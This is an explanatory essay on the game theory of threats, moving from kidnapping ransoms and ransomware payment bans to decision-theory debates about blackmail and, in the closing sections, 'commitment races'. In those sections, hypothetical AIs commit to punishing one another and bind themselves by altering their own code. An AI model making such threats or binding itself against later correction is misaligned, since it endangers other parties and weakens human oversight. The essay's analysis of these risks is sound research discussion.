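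A kidnapper who kills the hostage loses the ransom and could face a harsher punishment, so one who acts only in his own interest will release the hostage whatever the family offers. A family that was sure of this would offer nothing, and kidnapping would never pay. Selten therefore assumed that the kidnapper might kill irrationally, with probability *a*(1 − *C*/*D*), where *C* is the family's offer and *D* is the ransom demanded. The risk is *a* if the family offers nothing and falls to zero if it pays in full. The threat works only because the kidnapper may not act in his own interest, which was one of Ellsberg's ways of making a threat plausible. Most real kidnappers let their hostages go. Gilbert (2018), in *The U.S. believes that kidnapped journalist Austin Tice is still alive*, reports that more than 90 per cent of Colombia's 40,000 hostages survived.

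Let *W* be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for the family as the hostage's death. The family does best to pay in full as long as the demand is no higher than

*D* = *a*/(1 + *a*) × *W*/(1 − *q*).

Above this point the family offers less as the demand rises, so the kidnapper asks for this amount. Suppose *W* is $2.7 million, *a* is one half and *q* is 10 per cent. The kidnapper demands $1 million and gets it. If he demanded $2 million, the family would offer only $500,000 and accept a 37.5 per cent risk of losing the hostage. If he demanded $3 million, it would offer nothing.

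A kidnapper would leave this family alone if he knew that it would never pay, because he would risk prison and gain nothing. But once he has the hostage, the family has a 50 per cent chance of losing $2.7 million if it refuses, an average loss of $1.35 million. Paying costs $900,000 on average, because the police recover the ransom one time in ten. The family therefore pays, so a plan to refuse is not subgame perfect, and the kidnapper can foresee that the family will pay.

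Better policing raises the ransom in this model. If the chance of capture rises from 10 to 25 per cent, the ransom rises from $1 million to $1.2 million, because the family is more likely to get its money back and so will pay more. The kidnapper still expects to keep $900,000, so only the fear of punishment can deter him. If prison would be as bad for him as losing $5 million, he expects to gain $400,000 at the lower chance of capture and lose $350,000 at the higher one.

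*Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) makes the chance of capture depend on what happened to the hostage. If the police put extra effort into catching only kidnappers who kill, the ransom doesn't rise, because the family gets no money back from those captures. If the police were instead more likely to catch kidnappers who released their hostages, perhaps because freed hostages make good witnesses, killing the hostage could become rational.

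### Why governments break their pledges

In 1988, Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler used game theory to model governments' pledges to refuse hostage-takers' demands. Sandler and Arce (2003) explain in *Terrorism & game theory* that, in the 1988 model, such a pledge prevents hostage-taking only if four conditions hold. Terrorists must believe the pledge, the government must know in advance what it would lose by refusing, terrorists must gain only from concessions, and the government must spend enough on security to stop attempts from succeeding. Sandler and Arce consider all four doubtful in practice.

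The second condition fails because a government doesn't know whom terrorists will seize. Suppose giving in would do it 10 units of harm, including the encouragement to other kidnappers, while refusing would do 6 for a typical hostage and 50 for a class of schoolchildren. The government will keep its pledge for the typical hostage but break it for the schoolchildren. In 1974 Israel, which had a policy of not negotiating, was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren held at Maalot. A government that will break its pledge for the most valuable hostages also gives terrorists a reason to seize them.

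Lapan and Sandler concluded that only a constraint on the government's discretion, such as a constitutional amendment or a heavy punishment, would stop it from breaking its pledge. They also considered how breaking it would harm the government's reputation.

### How much refusal deters

A kidnapper weighs the cost of an attempt against the ransom and the chance that someone will pay it. If an attempt costs 20, including the risk of prison, and a ransom brings 100, kidnapping is profitable whenever the chance of payment is above 20 per cent. Cutting that chance from 90 to 50 per cent reduces the kidnapper's expected profit from 70 to 30, which is not enough to deter him.

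The effect becomes gradual when kidnappers have different costs. Imagine 100 potential kidnappers, of whom 40 have a cost of 20, 30 have a cost of 40, 20 have a cost of 60 and 10 have a cost of 80. The table shows what happens as payment becomes less likely.

| Chance of payment | Kidnappings | Ransoms paid | Hostages nobody ransoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 70% | 90 | 63 | 27 |
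| 50% | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the chance of payment from 90 to 50 per cent now prevents 30 kidnappings but raises the number of unransomed hostages from 10 to 35. In this example, a government that refuses half the time puts more hostages in danger than one that nearly always pays or nearly always refuses. The exact numbers depend on the assumed costs, but a policy of refusing only some of the time will be dangerous wherever many kidnappers can operate cheaply.

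Refusal also does not deter kidnappers who want something other than a ransom. A group that values publicity or revenge at 25 and faces costs of 20 will take hostages even if nobody ever pays.

Refusal also doesn't protect a country's citizens if kidnappers seize foreigners without knowing where they come from. Suppose that one in five potential victims comes from a country that never pays, and that the rest bring a ransom 90 per cent of the time. A gang that can't tell them apart expects payment 72 per cent of the time. Only the refusing country's hostages suffer for its refusals, but whatever deterrence those refusals produce protects other countries' citizens too. Each government therefore has a reason to pay quietly for its own citizens while encouraging other governments to refuse.

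### Laws, pledges and secret payments

Italy tried to take the decision away from families. Gangs had kidnapped hundreds of people there since the late 1960s. A 1991 law requires the authorities to freeze the assets of a victim's close relatives and prohibits insurance against ransoms. The freeze takes effect just when the family most wants to pay, and the family can't lift it. In the earlier example, suppose the freeze left the family able to raise only $200,000. A kidnapper with a 10 per cent chance of capture would expect to keep $180,000 and lose $500,000 through punishment, so he would not try.

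Even when a family's assets are frozen, relatives may have hidden money or friends who will lend to them, and the search for cash can prolong the captivity. *Ransom Kidnapping* (2019) concludes that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping rarer but may have unintended effects on deaths. But Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, finds that bans on ransom in Italy and Colombia had little apparent effect. Kidnapping in Italy had peaked in the late 1970s, well before the law, and the police were also breaking up the gangs, so it is hard to know how much of the later decline the freeze caused.

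The American policy is much less binding. In March 1973 terrorists seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Richard Nixon told reporters that the government would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the terrorists killed two Americans and a Belgian. Jenkins, who began studying hostage cases at the RAND Corporation in the 1970s, says that Nixon's answer to a specific question became general policy. A later president could depart from it, and in 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon.

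The policy also applies only to the American government. The government discourages families and employers from paying but doesn't stop them, and President Barack Obama confirmed in 2015 that it would not prosecute families. Other governments have often made concessions to free Americans. A kidnapper can therefore believe that the American government won't pay and still expect money from someone else. Britain's government also refuses to pay, and its law goes further by making it a crime to give money to terrorists and, since 2015, for an insurer to reimburse a ransom paid to them.

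Several other European governments have reportedly paid while denying it. Chatham House's *‘We do not negotiate with terrorists’* (2022) describes the view that millions of euros from France, Germany and Spain greatly strengthened al-Qaeda's branch in North Africa. Gilbert names France, Spain and Switzerland as the worst offenders. Secrecy lets a government save a hostage without openly abandoning its policy. But the kidnappers know whether they got the money, so secrecy protects the government's reputation better with voters and allies than with kidnappers.

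### Do refusals prevent kidnappings?

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, estimated how terrorists' success in one period affected the number of kidnappings that followed. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly made concessions, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They used a statistical model to look for dates when each group's rate of kidnappings changed. Terrorists' successes led to an estimated 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 per cent more between 1978 and 2013.

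These figures compare each group with what the model predicts would have happened without the concessions. They don't mean that countries that paid suffered 87 per cent more kidnappings than countries that refused. In Horner (2016), *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, Sandler summarised the result by saying that buying one hostage's freedom leads to about one more kidnapping.

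*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by the think tank New America, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens became hostages. This seems to be evidence against the view that refusing to pay deters kidnapping. The study used public information on 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. The hostages included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons.

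A fair comparison of kidnapping counts must account for how many people were at risk. Relative to population, kidnappers took about 0.7 Americans per million, compared with a little over two per million for both France and Britain. The American figure seems to favour refusal, while the similar figures for France and Britain suggest that it makes no difference. Population is a poor measure of risk, however, because the comparison depends on how many aid workers, journalists and engineers each country sends to dangerous places.

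Brandt and colleagues' estimates have a different weakness. Concessions and kidnappings could both have risen because kidnapping groups became stronger. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda operated in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to seize than Americans or Britons. The second and third groups of countries also overlap heavily, so their similar results do not independently confirm each other. The recorded difference in how often kidnappers won concessions is also fairly small. From 2001 to 2013, they won them in 23.8 per cent of cases involving the ten conceding countries and in 10.7 per cent of those involving Americans. Secret payments probably make the first figure too low.

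Older cases show how concessions can encourage more kidnappings. Brazil released 15 prisoners in 1969 in exchange for the American ambassador. Guerrillas then got 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. In Argentina, where the government refused, guerrillas turned to companies, which paid ransoms that rose into the tens of millions of dollars. Yet kidnappings continued for a time in Uruguay even though the government refused to make concessions; the guerrillas there often wanted publicity. Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and destroying their groups reduced kidnapping more than any policy on concessions did.

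### What happens to the hostages

The evidence on hostages' fates is starker. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of hostages from EU countries other than Britain, 33 per cent of Britons and 25 per cent of Americans. Captors murdered 90 Western hostages, of whom 41 were American and 14 British. A 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point, which Jenkins reviews, found that jihadists killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of their other Western hostages.

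Part of this gap may come from deterrence. If a refusal policy deters kidnappers who want money, those who remain are more likely to want revenge or publicity, and such kidnappers treat hostages worse. Suppose that without the policy, kidnappers who free 90 per cent of their hostages take 80 people, and groups that free 20 per cent take another 20. Then 76 per cent of the hostages go free. If the policy prevents half of the first kind of kidnapping, only 67 per cent of the remaining hostages go free, even though the policy has made no captive worse off and the number not freed has fallen from 24 to 20.

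This effect probably isn't large enough to explain the whole gap. To bring the rate in the example down to 25 per cent, the policy would have to deter nearly all of the 80 kidnappings for money. That is hard to believe, because kidnappers took more Americans than people of any other Western nationality.

Jihadists' hostility to the United States is another explanation. Death rates vary greatly with the captor. In Loertscher and Milton's figures, jihadists killed 32 per cent of their British hostages, while other kidnappers killed only 6 per cent. Comparing hostages held by the same group partly controls for this difference. Islamic State held four Americans in Syria. It killed three, and the fourth died in captivity. It released 14 of its 16 hostages from continental Europe. These numbers are small, and the group may have hated Americans more, but it was also hostile to France, whose citizens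 it often released.

New America counts 16 deaths among French hostages, 12 of them after the government decided in 2010 to pay ransoms less often. But France also began attempting more rescues, and some hostages died in those attempts or in reprisals for them, so the figures can't isolate the effect of refusing ransom.

The databases miss some cases. Families and employers often keep a kidnapping secret while they negotiate, and those who succeed quickly may never reveal it. Researchers also don't know how every recorded case ended. New America reported that 43 per cent of American hostages died, remained captive or were unaccounted for. Excluding unknown outcomes lowers that figure to 28 per cent, compared with an average of 12 per cent for all Western hostages.

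The two main studies can both be right. Payments may encourage kidnapping in general, while one country's refusal does little to protect its own citizens where gangs seize whoever is available. The evidence that refusal endangers captives seems to me stronger than the evidence that it protects their compatriots from kidnapping. That doesn't settle whether governments should refuse, since ransoms also pay for weapons and future attacks.

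### Ransomware

Ransomware is software that locks or steals an organisation's data so that criminals can demand money to restore it or keep it private. Governments can regulate ransomware payments more easily than payments for hostages, because many of the victims are public bodies with audited accounts. North Carolina banned payments by state and local agencies in 2021, and Florida did the same in 2022. North Carolina's law also forbids agencies to communicate with the attackers. Attacks on public bodies continued in both states, although this doesn't show whether the bans reduced their number.

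Britain plans a broader ban. The government opened a consultation in January 2025 and confirmed in July that it would go ahead with the ban. Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that 72 per cent of respondents supported a ban for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and 60 per cent thought it would deter attacks on them. On 3 December 2026 the government announced that the ban would cover hospitals, schools, councils, power stations and transport hubs, among others. The ban will go into the National Security Bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world*.

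The ban was therefore still a proposal in early December. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the announcement gave no timetable and did not say how the ban would be enforced, although the BBC reported that there would be fines. Medium and large businesses would be free to pay but would have to report attacks. An earlier proposal would also have made businesses notify the government before paying, but the announcement did not mention this requirement.

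Other countries rely more on reporting. Since May 2025 Australia has required businesses with a turnover above A$3 million to report a ransom payment within 72 hours. A 2022 American law calls for operators of critical infrastructure to report payments within 24 hours. Reporting helps investigators trace the money and shows governments whether refusals are becoming more common, but it doesn't bind anyone to refuse.

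The best independent figures come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites the company's estimate that victims paid about $820 million in 2025, when the total fell for the second year in a row. Fewer than 30 per cent of victims paid, the lowest rate on record. Estimates of the total tend to rise later as investigators identify more of the criminals' accounts.

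Lower payment rates do not necessarily mean fewer attacks. Criminals can rent ransomware from its developers, which makes each attack cheap. If an attack costs $20,000 and a ransom brings in $1 million, attacks are profitable on average as long as more than 2 per cent of victims pay. A fall in the payment rate from 60 to 30 per cent would halve the average revenue per attack, but attacks would still be profitable.

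### Who a ban would protect

Most attackers look for vulnerable networks in any country. Participants in a 2025 workshop at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, pointed out that Britain probably has only a single-digit percentage of the world's victims. If 30 per cent of victims would otherwise pay, and the ban covered 1 per cent of all victims, the share who pay would fall to 29.7 per cent. An attacker who can't tell which victims the ban covers would hardly notice the difference.

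However, attackers often learn whose network they have entered before they lock it, and some may then leave an organisation that can't pay for one that can. Computer Weekly's opinion article *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* predicts that they will move to private companies, suppliers and smaller firms with weaker defences. Argentina's guerrillas similarly turned from the government to companies. The ban might still be worthwhile if it shifted attacks from hospitals to firms whose failure would do less harm, but it would then be transferring risk as well as reducing it.

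Hospitals are also the hardest case for the ban itself. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for London hospitals. The attack disrupted thousands of appointments and operations, and one hospital trust later said the delays had contributed to a patient's death. An exemption for threats to life would let a hospital pay in such an emergency, but attackers would then know what kind of emergency to create. If an attack costs 20 and the ransom is 100, as before, even a 25 per cent chance of an exemption would make an attack worthwhile. Without exemptions, ministers might have to let patients suffer to deter later attacks, and criminals may doubt that ministers would do so. The Synnovis case also shows why it matters whether the ban covers suppliers, a question the government had not settled when it responded to the consultation.

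A fine, like the house buyer's forfeit, deters payment only if it exceeds what the organisation would save by paying the ransom. If refusing would cost an organisation £10 million and the ransom is £1 million, a fine of less than £9 million leaves it better off paying both. A large fine on a public hospital would also take money from patient care. Personal penalties for managers might be a stronger deterrent, but they would punish people who were trying to limit the damage from a crime.

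A victim who pays illegally has to hide the payment, perhaps by using a consultant or a foreign subsidiary. The criminals can then threaten to reveal the payment as well. An organisation that plans to pay secretly also has reason to conceal the attack, which undermines the duty to report it. A ban could therefore reduce reported payments while giving investigators less information. Public bodies would find it harder than private firms to hide a payment, and many already have policies against paying, so a ban may change their conduct less than its supporters hope.

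Reliable backups and tested plans for working without computers reduce the harm from refusing to pay. In Selten's game the ransom is proportional to *W*, the harm from losing the hostage, so halving the harm halves the most a criminal can demand. An organisation that can restore its systems in a day may prefer to refuse even after an attack, in which case it doesn't need to commit to refusing in advance. But backups do not help against a threat to publish stolen data, because the criminals still have their copy.

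## Blackmail of someone whose response can be predicted

A ransomware gang that threatens to publish stolen data usually has to guess whether the victim will pay. If it could predict her answer, it would leave her alone whenever it expected her to refuse, since publishing the data earns it nothing. Her readiness to refuse would then protect her from being threatened. But if the gang predicts wrongly and threatens her anyway, it will publish her data if she refuses. Philosophers and other writers on decision theory disagree about whether she should still refuse.

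### Alice's button

Tobias Baumann, who writes about preventing extreme suffering in the future, gives an example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each and care only about money. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

If Alice is bound to carry out the threat, she gains 1,000 when Bob pays and loses 500 when he refuses. If she thinks he will pay with probability *p*, her expected gain is 1,000*p* − 500(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above one third. Without a binding commitment, a failed threat would cost her nothing, but Bob would have little reason to believe the threat.

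Suppose Alice always threatens people who pay. If Bob always pays, he loses $1,000. If he never pays, he loses $10,000 each time Alice mistakes him for someone who pays, threatens him and presses the button. Never paying is better for him on average as long as this happens less than 10 per cent of the time.

Alice may also fail to threaten some people who would have paid, because she wrongly expects them to refuse. The table covers the case where she predicts both kinds of people equally well, threatens only those she expects to pay, and always presses the button if they refuse.

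| Accuracy of Alice's predictions | Average loss if Bob always pays | Average loss if Bob never pays |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $800 | $2,000 |
| 90% | $900 | $1,000 |
| 95% | $950 | $500 |
| 99% | $990 | $100 |

Refusing becomes the better policy for Bob once the blackmailer's accuracy in predicting his response exceeds ten in eleven, or about 91 per cent. Being predictable therefore helps Bob if he refuses but hurts him if he pays.

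Bob could also pay some of the time, like the responder who sometimes accepts an unfair offer. If Alice knows that he pays slightly less than a third of the time, she gains nothing by threatening him. If she threatens him anyway, he loses about $7,000 on average instead of $10,000.

Another defence is to make the threat more expensive for Alice to carry out. Suppose Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of her money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Baumann points out that this is equivalent to making Alice's button cost her $2,500 and Bob $11,000, assuming he can go into debt. Alice would then need to think Bob more than 71 per cent likely to pay for the threat to be worthwhile. But once Alice has destroyed his money, Bob gains nothing by pressing his own button, so his threat is hard to believe for the same reason as hers.

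### What three decision theories advise

Suppose Bob has received Alice's threat. He never committed to refusing, nobody else will learn what he does, and he is sure Alice will press the button if he doesn't pay.

In causal decision theory, the best act is the one with the best expected effects. Nothing Bob does now can affect whether Alice threatened him. Paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs him $10,000, so he should pay. He should pay even if he is unsure whether Alice will press the button, as long as he thinks the chance is more than 10 per cent.

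Alice's decision theory also matters. If Bob refuses, pressing the button would cost her $500 and gain her nothing, so if she follows causal decision theory and nothing binds her, she won't press it. Bob could then ignore her threat. To make it credible, she would have to give up the choice beforehand, perhaps by connecting the button to a timer that only his payment can stop.

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them. Before Bob hears from Alice, learning that he will refuse any threat would be good news, because people who refuse receive fewer threats. Baumann therefore counts evidential theory among those that can favour refusal. But once Bob has read the threat, his choice can't be evidence that Alice didn't send it. If he takes account of what he knows, he pays, as he would under causal theory.

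Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory as an alternative to both. It treats a decision as the output of a procedure that may run in more than one place. If Alice predicts Bob by working out how he reasons, his procedure has in effect already run once, in her prediction. Bob should therefore ask what would happen if the procedure led to refusal both in her prediction and in his actual decision. Alice would probably have foreseen the refusal and never threatened him. If her predictions are 99 per cent accurate, refusing loses him $100 on average and paying loses him $990, so he refuses even after she has threatened him.

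### The termite letter

Causal and evidential theory give different advice in a case called XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares use against evidential theory. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. The rumour has a 1 per cent chance of being true. A stranger who is always honest, and who predicts people almost perfectly, finds out whether it is true and considers writing to ask her for $1,000. The letter explains that he sends it only if exactly one of two statements is true: either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two".)

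When the letter arrives, she can be almost certain that the house is sound if she pays and that it has termites if she refuses. Someone who follows evidential theory therefore compares losing $1,000 with losing $1 million, and pays. Someone who follows causal theory refuses, because paying does not affect whether the house has termites. Someone who follows functional theory also refuses, because the way she makes decisions affects whether she gets the letter but not whether the house has termites.

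Someone who always pays gets the letter whenever her house is sound, which is 99 per cent of the time. She loses an average of $10,000 to termites and $990 to payments. Someone who never pays gets the letter only if she has termites, but her average loss is $10,000, which is $990 less.

The stranger makes money from people who will pay to receive good news. He isn't making a threat, since he has no power over the termites.

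| | Alice's threat, once made | The termite letter |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Pay | Refuse |
| Evidential decision theory | Pay | Pay |
| Functional decision theory | Refuse | Refuse |

### Choosing a policy in advance

An agent is updateless if it follows whichever policy looked best before it learned about its present situation. The standard example is a bet on a coin. If the coin lands heads, a reliable predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, provided he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $450 (half of $1,000 minus half of $100), so an updateless agent pays.

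The same reasoning favours refusing Alice. Before any threat, Bob's best policy is never to pay, as long as he expects to suffer for refusing less than 10 per cent of the time. If he is updateless, he sticks to that policy when a threat arrives, whether he otherwise follows causal or evidential theory. An updateless follower of evidential theory also refuses to pay in response to the termite letter, because before the letter arrives, a policy of paying is no sign that the house is sound.

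If Bob is updateless, he should refuse only if refusing was the best policy according to his original beliefs. If he originally believed that a fifth of the people who refuse lose everything, refusing would cost him $2,000 on average, so his best policy would be to pay. He would then have to keep to that policy even after learning that Alice's predictions are excellent.

Baumann suggests that updateless agents might also have a reason not to make threats. Before Alice knew whether she would have the button, she had to consider both roles. A successful threat just moves $1,000 from one person to the other, but a failed one destroys $10,500. If her decision is linked closely enough to those of other potential extortionists, her best policy is never to threaten, even when she turns out to have the button. Such a link is a large assumption, since most extortionists have probably never thought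 about threats this way.

### Is refusing simply a mistake?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the theory's advice to refuse to pay a blackmailer "insane". He imagines someone who can keep a ruinous secret hidden by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim knows that he will never be in such a situation again. Under functional decision theory, he should refuse because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz considers this irrelevant because the victim is already being blackmailed.

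Defenders of functional theory answer that people who follow it end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on whom one compares. Among people who face the blackmailer, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse lose everything. Over a lifetime, people who refuse may do better because blackmailers avoid them. He accepts that purely selfish people might do better in a world like ours if they followed functional theory, but he doesn't think this makes its advice correct. Parfit had similarly objected to Gauthier that a disposition can be worth having even if acting on it is irrational.

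Schwarz would rather change what people want. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay, and refusing is rational for him under causal theory. Blackmailers who know about his pride will leave him alone. But if a blackmailer misjudges him and threatens him anyway, he will refuse and be ruined. MacIntosh proposed the same kind of solution for nuclear retaliation, and it has the same drawback.

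Functional theory also has a technical problem, because it requires Bob to suppose that his decision procedure gives a different answer from the one it really gives. If the procedure is a mathematical function, he is supposing something mathematically impossible, and in ordinary logic anything follows from an impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for such suppositions. In Baumann's example, Bob can avoid the problem by using Alice's record of accuracy. Other cases are harder, such as when a blackmailer models Bob only roughly and it isn't clear how much of his procedure her prediction shares.

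*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* keeps the advice to refuse blackmail without claiming that refusing is the better act. (LessWrong is a website where much of this debate has taken place.) In the essay's example, a near-perfect predictor threatens to reveal something embarrassing unless the victim pays $100, and making the threat is slightly bad for him. Everyone agrees that if she could bind herself beforehand not to pay, she should. The essay therefore recommends committing as soon as possible to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. Someone who has done this refuses out of loyalty to her earlier self, and she can admit that paying would now be better for her.

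The essay tests this on an extreme case adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. The last person in the universe must choose between two transparent boxes. Choosing the right-hand box will cover his home in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn him to death if he chooses it. A long-dead predictor, who is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb there only if he predicted that the man would choose the right-hand box. Always choosing the left-hand box almost certainly avoids both the bomb and the glitter, so the man might well have committed to doing so. The essay accepts that this commitment requires him to choose the left-hand box and die even though he can see the bomb, but leaves open whether a real person could make himself do it.

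Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, objected that this gives up too much. He wants a theory on which people can always simply do what is rational, and sees no reason to abandon that aim until someone shows it is impossible. The essay's author also doubts that the reframing ultimately works and offers it mainly to make the advice easier to accept.

The reframing clarifies the disagreement with Schwarz, who can agree that it is good to commit to refusing. But it helps only people who commit before the blackmailer predicts their response. Someone who first thinks about the matter when his letter arrives can still commit to refusing, but too late to influence his prediction. Functional theory tells her to refuse regardless, so the dispute about the single act remains in her case.

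### The advantage of committing first

Alice can use the same reasoning as Bob. Suppose each can predict the other perfectly. If Bob resolves never to pay, Alice foresees this and makes no threat. But she could equally well commit to pressing the button if he doesn't pay, and Bob would foresee that and pay. Baumann concludes that better prediction doesn't clearly favour either side. If only one of them can predict the other, the worse predictor may even have the advantage, because the better predictor can see the other's commitments and has to adapt to them.

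*Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) shows when it is better to commit first. In one of its examples, one player chooses a row and the other a column, and the row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

The column player does better with Left whatever the row player does, so without commitments the row player chooses Top and each gets 2. If the column player first commits to answering Top with Right and Bottom with Left, the row player must choose between 0 and 1, so she plays Bottom and the column player gets 3. The row player also gains by committing first. If she commits to Top before he commits to anything, his best response is Left, and she gets 2 instead of 1.

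Harrenstein and colleagues prove that when two players can make their commitments conditional on what the other does, neither is ever worse off for committing first. Committing first can leave a player worse off when commitments are unconditional, as in matching pennies.

It isn't true with three players either. In another of their examples, two allies with identical payoffs face an opponent. One ally's choice makes a difference only if the other two players have already chosen the combination he wants, so he has nothing to threaten them with. If he commits first and the opponent second, the opponent can force the other ally to cooperate with her, and the allies get 1 each. If the other ally commits first, he can threaten the opponent, and the allies get 2 each, so the weaker ally does better by waiting.

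The proof assumes that the players commit in a fixed order and that each sees the earlier commitments. When the players determine the order, both may try to commit first.

### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes this danger among agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and will give in to any threat they believe. Whichever of them commits first can largely control what the others do.

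By "first", Kokotajlo means before learning what the other side has committed to, which may not be the same as earlier in time. Bob can lose the race just by thinking carefully about Alice, if he concludes that she has probably committed herself and adapts to that. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before it learns or thinks much more, even though learning and thinking are how it would discover that a commitment was a bad idea.

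Hasty commitments can clash even when both sides only want to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences (AIs with abilities as broad as a human's) that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

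Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units of something, and A can use all 10 but B can use only 6. The Nash solution gives each of them 5, because that maximises the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each 62.5 per cent of its maximum, which is 6.25 for A and 3.75 for B. If A has committed to the second rule and B to the first, A demands 6.25 and B demands 5. Together they demand 11.25 units, and each is bound to punish the other for asking too much.

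Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes even intelligent agents to commit while they still know too little to foresee this and make better commitments. One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that AIs could bind themselves far more firmly by altering their own code, and that some might be harder to punish or care less about their reputations. People are also bad at making absolute commitments, which may protect them. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't really bind himself.

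### Would capable agents avoid the race?

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to commitments. Under his rule for the ultimatum game, a responder rejects unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable. Committing earlier doesn't help the proposer, because the responder follows the same rule no matter when the proposer committed. On this view, an agent who understands how capable agents respond has no reason to race.

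Kokotajlo agrees that rational agents would probably handle such situations well, but he isn't confident that the AIs people build will be rational, at least at first. Wei Dai doubts that anyone knows what the rational response is in general. He has worked on the problem since 2009 and can't turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a decision theory. Yudkowsky has conceded that he was describing properties a solution should have and couldn't derive a solution from first principles.

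In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni makes a more basic objection. A policy of refusing unfair demands deters someone who learns of the policy and then chooses the best response to it. But the person with this policy avoids adapting to the other side's commitments, and the other side may do the same. It may have committed earlier, when it expected to meet people who give in.

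Baumann's example shows how this could happen. Suppose Alice has never studied Bob and thinks that half of all potential victims would pay. She connects her button to a machine that will threaten the next person she meets and carry out the threat if that person refuses. She expects to gain 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 500, or $250, on average. Bob has committed never to pay because he expects people like Alice to predict him correctly 98 per cent of the time, which makes his average loss $200, rather than almost $1,000 if he were willing to pay. Both choices are sensible given what Alice and Bob believe, but when they meet, Alice loses $500 and Bob loses $10,000.

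If Alice commits herself without looking at Bob, his policy has no effect on her. She responds to how she thinks people in general behave, so she would be deterred only if she believed that at least two thirds of them refuse. Most of the benefit of each refusal goes to other people, as it does when a government refuses to pay a ransom.

Yudkowsky's answer would work if nearly all capable agents reasoned alike, because each could then expect the others to refuse. DiGiovanni doubts that they would reason alike. Even agents who accept the same decision theory may start with different beliefs about whom they will meet, or simplify the problem in different ways. He expects extreme demands to be unusual, because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, but he claims that nobody can be confident that the risk of conflict will deter every powerful agent from making them.

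### Does updatelessness help?

An updateless agent doesn't have to lock in a crude demand today, because it can later do what a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to. DiGiovanni accepts that this would prevent merely careless commitments. But if two updateless agents ignore what they learn about each other's demands, they are in effect choosing simultaneously.

In the earlier example of two drivers heading for each other, each gets −100 in a crash. If only one swerves, she gets −1 and the other gets 5. Suppose that both get 0 if both swerve. A driver then does best to go straight if she is more than about 95 per cent sure that the other will swerve. If both start out 97 per cent sure, both will go straight, and being updateless will stop them from changing their minds when they see each other coming.

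In 2024, critics of updatelessness argued that this reflects an unavoidable trade-off. Responding to what it learns about others makes an agent less likely to crash, but lets others exploit its responses. An agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

Yudkowsky replied that a properly updateless agent never has to fear information, since it can respond to whatever it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. His critics agreed, but pointed out that the earlier self still had to judge, with limited knowledge, which responses others would exploit. Agents with different starting beliefs would judge this differently, and their policies could conflict.

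One suggested compromise is for an agent to be updateless about observations but not about the results of its own reasoning. Thinking longer would then never be a disadvantage, so the agent would have no reason to commit before thinking. But it could lose to others who commit early and count on it to work out that they have. It would do well only if most others followed the same rule.

Greater intelligence might not solve the problem either. A more intelligent agent gets better at any task of fixed difficulty, but bargaining with an equally intelligent agent is like playing chess against a copy of oneself. Both sides get better at finding agreements, but also at finding ways to take a little more. It is unknown which effect would be larger.

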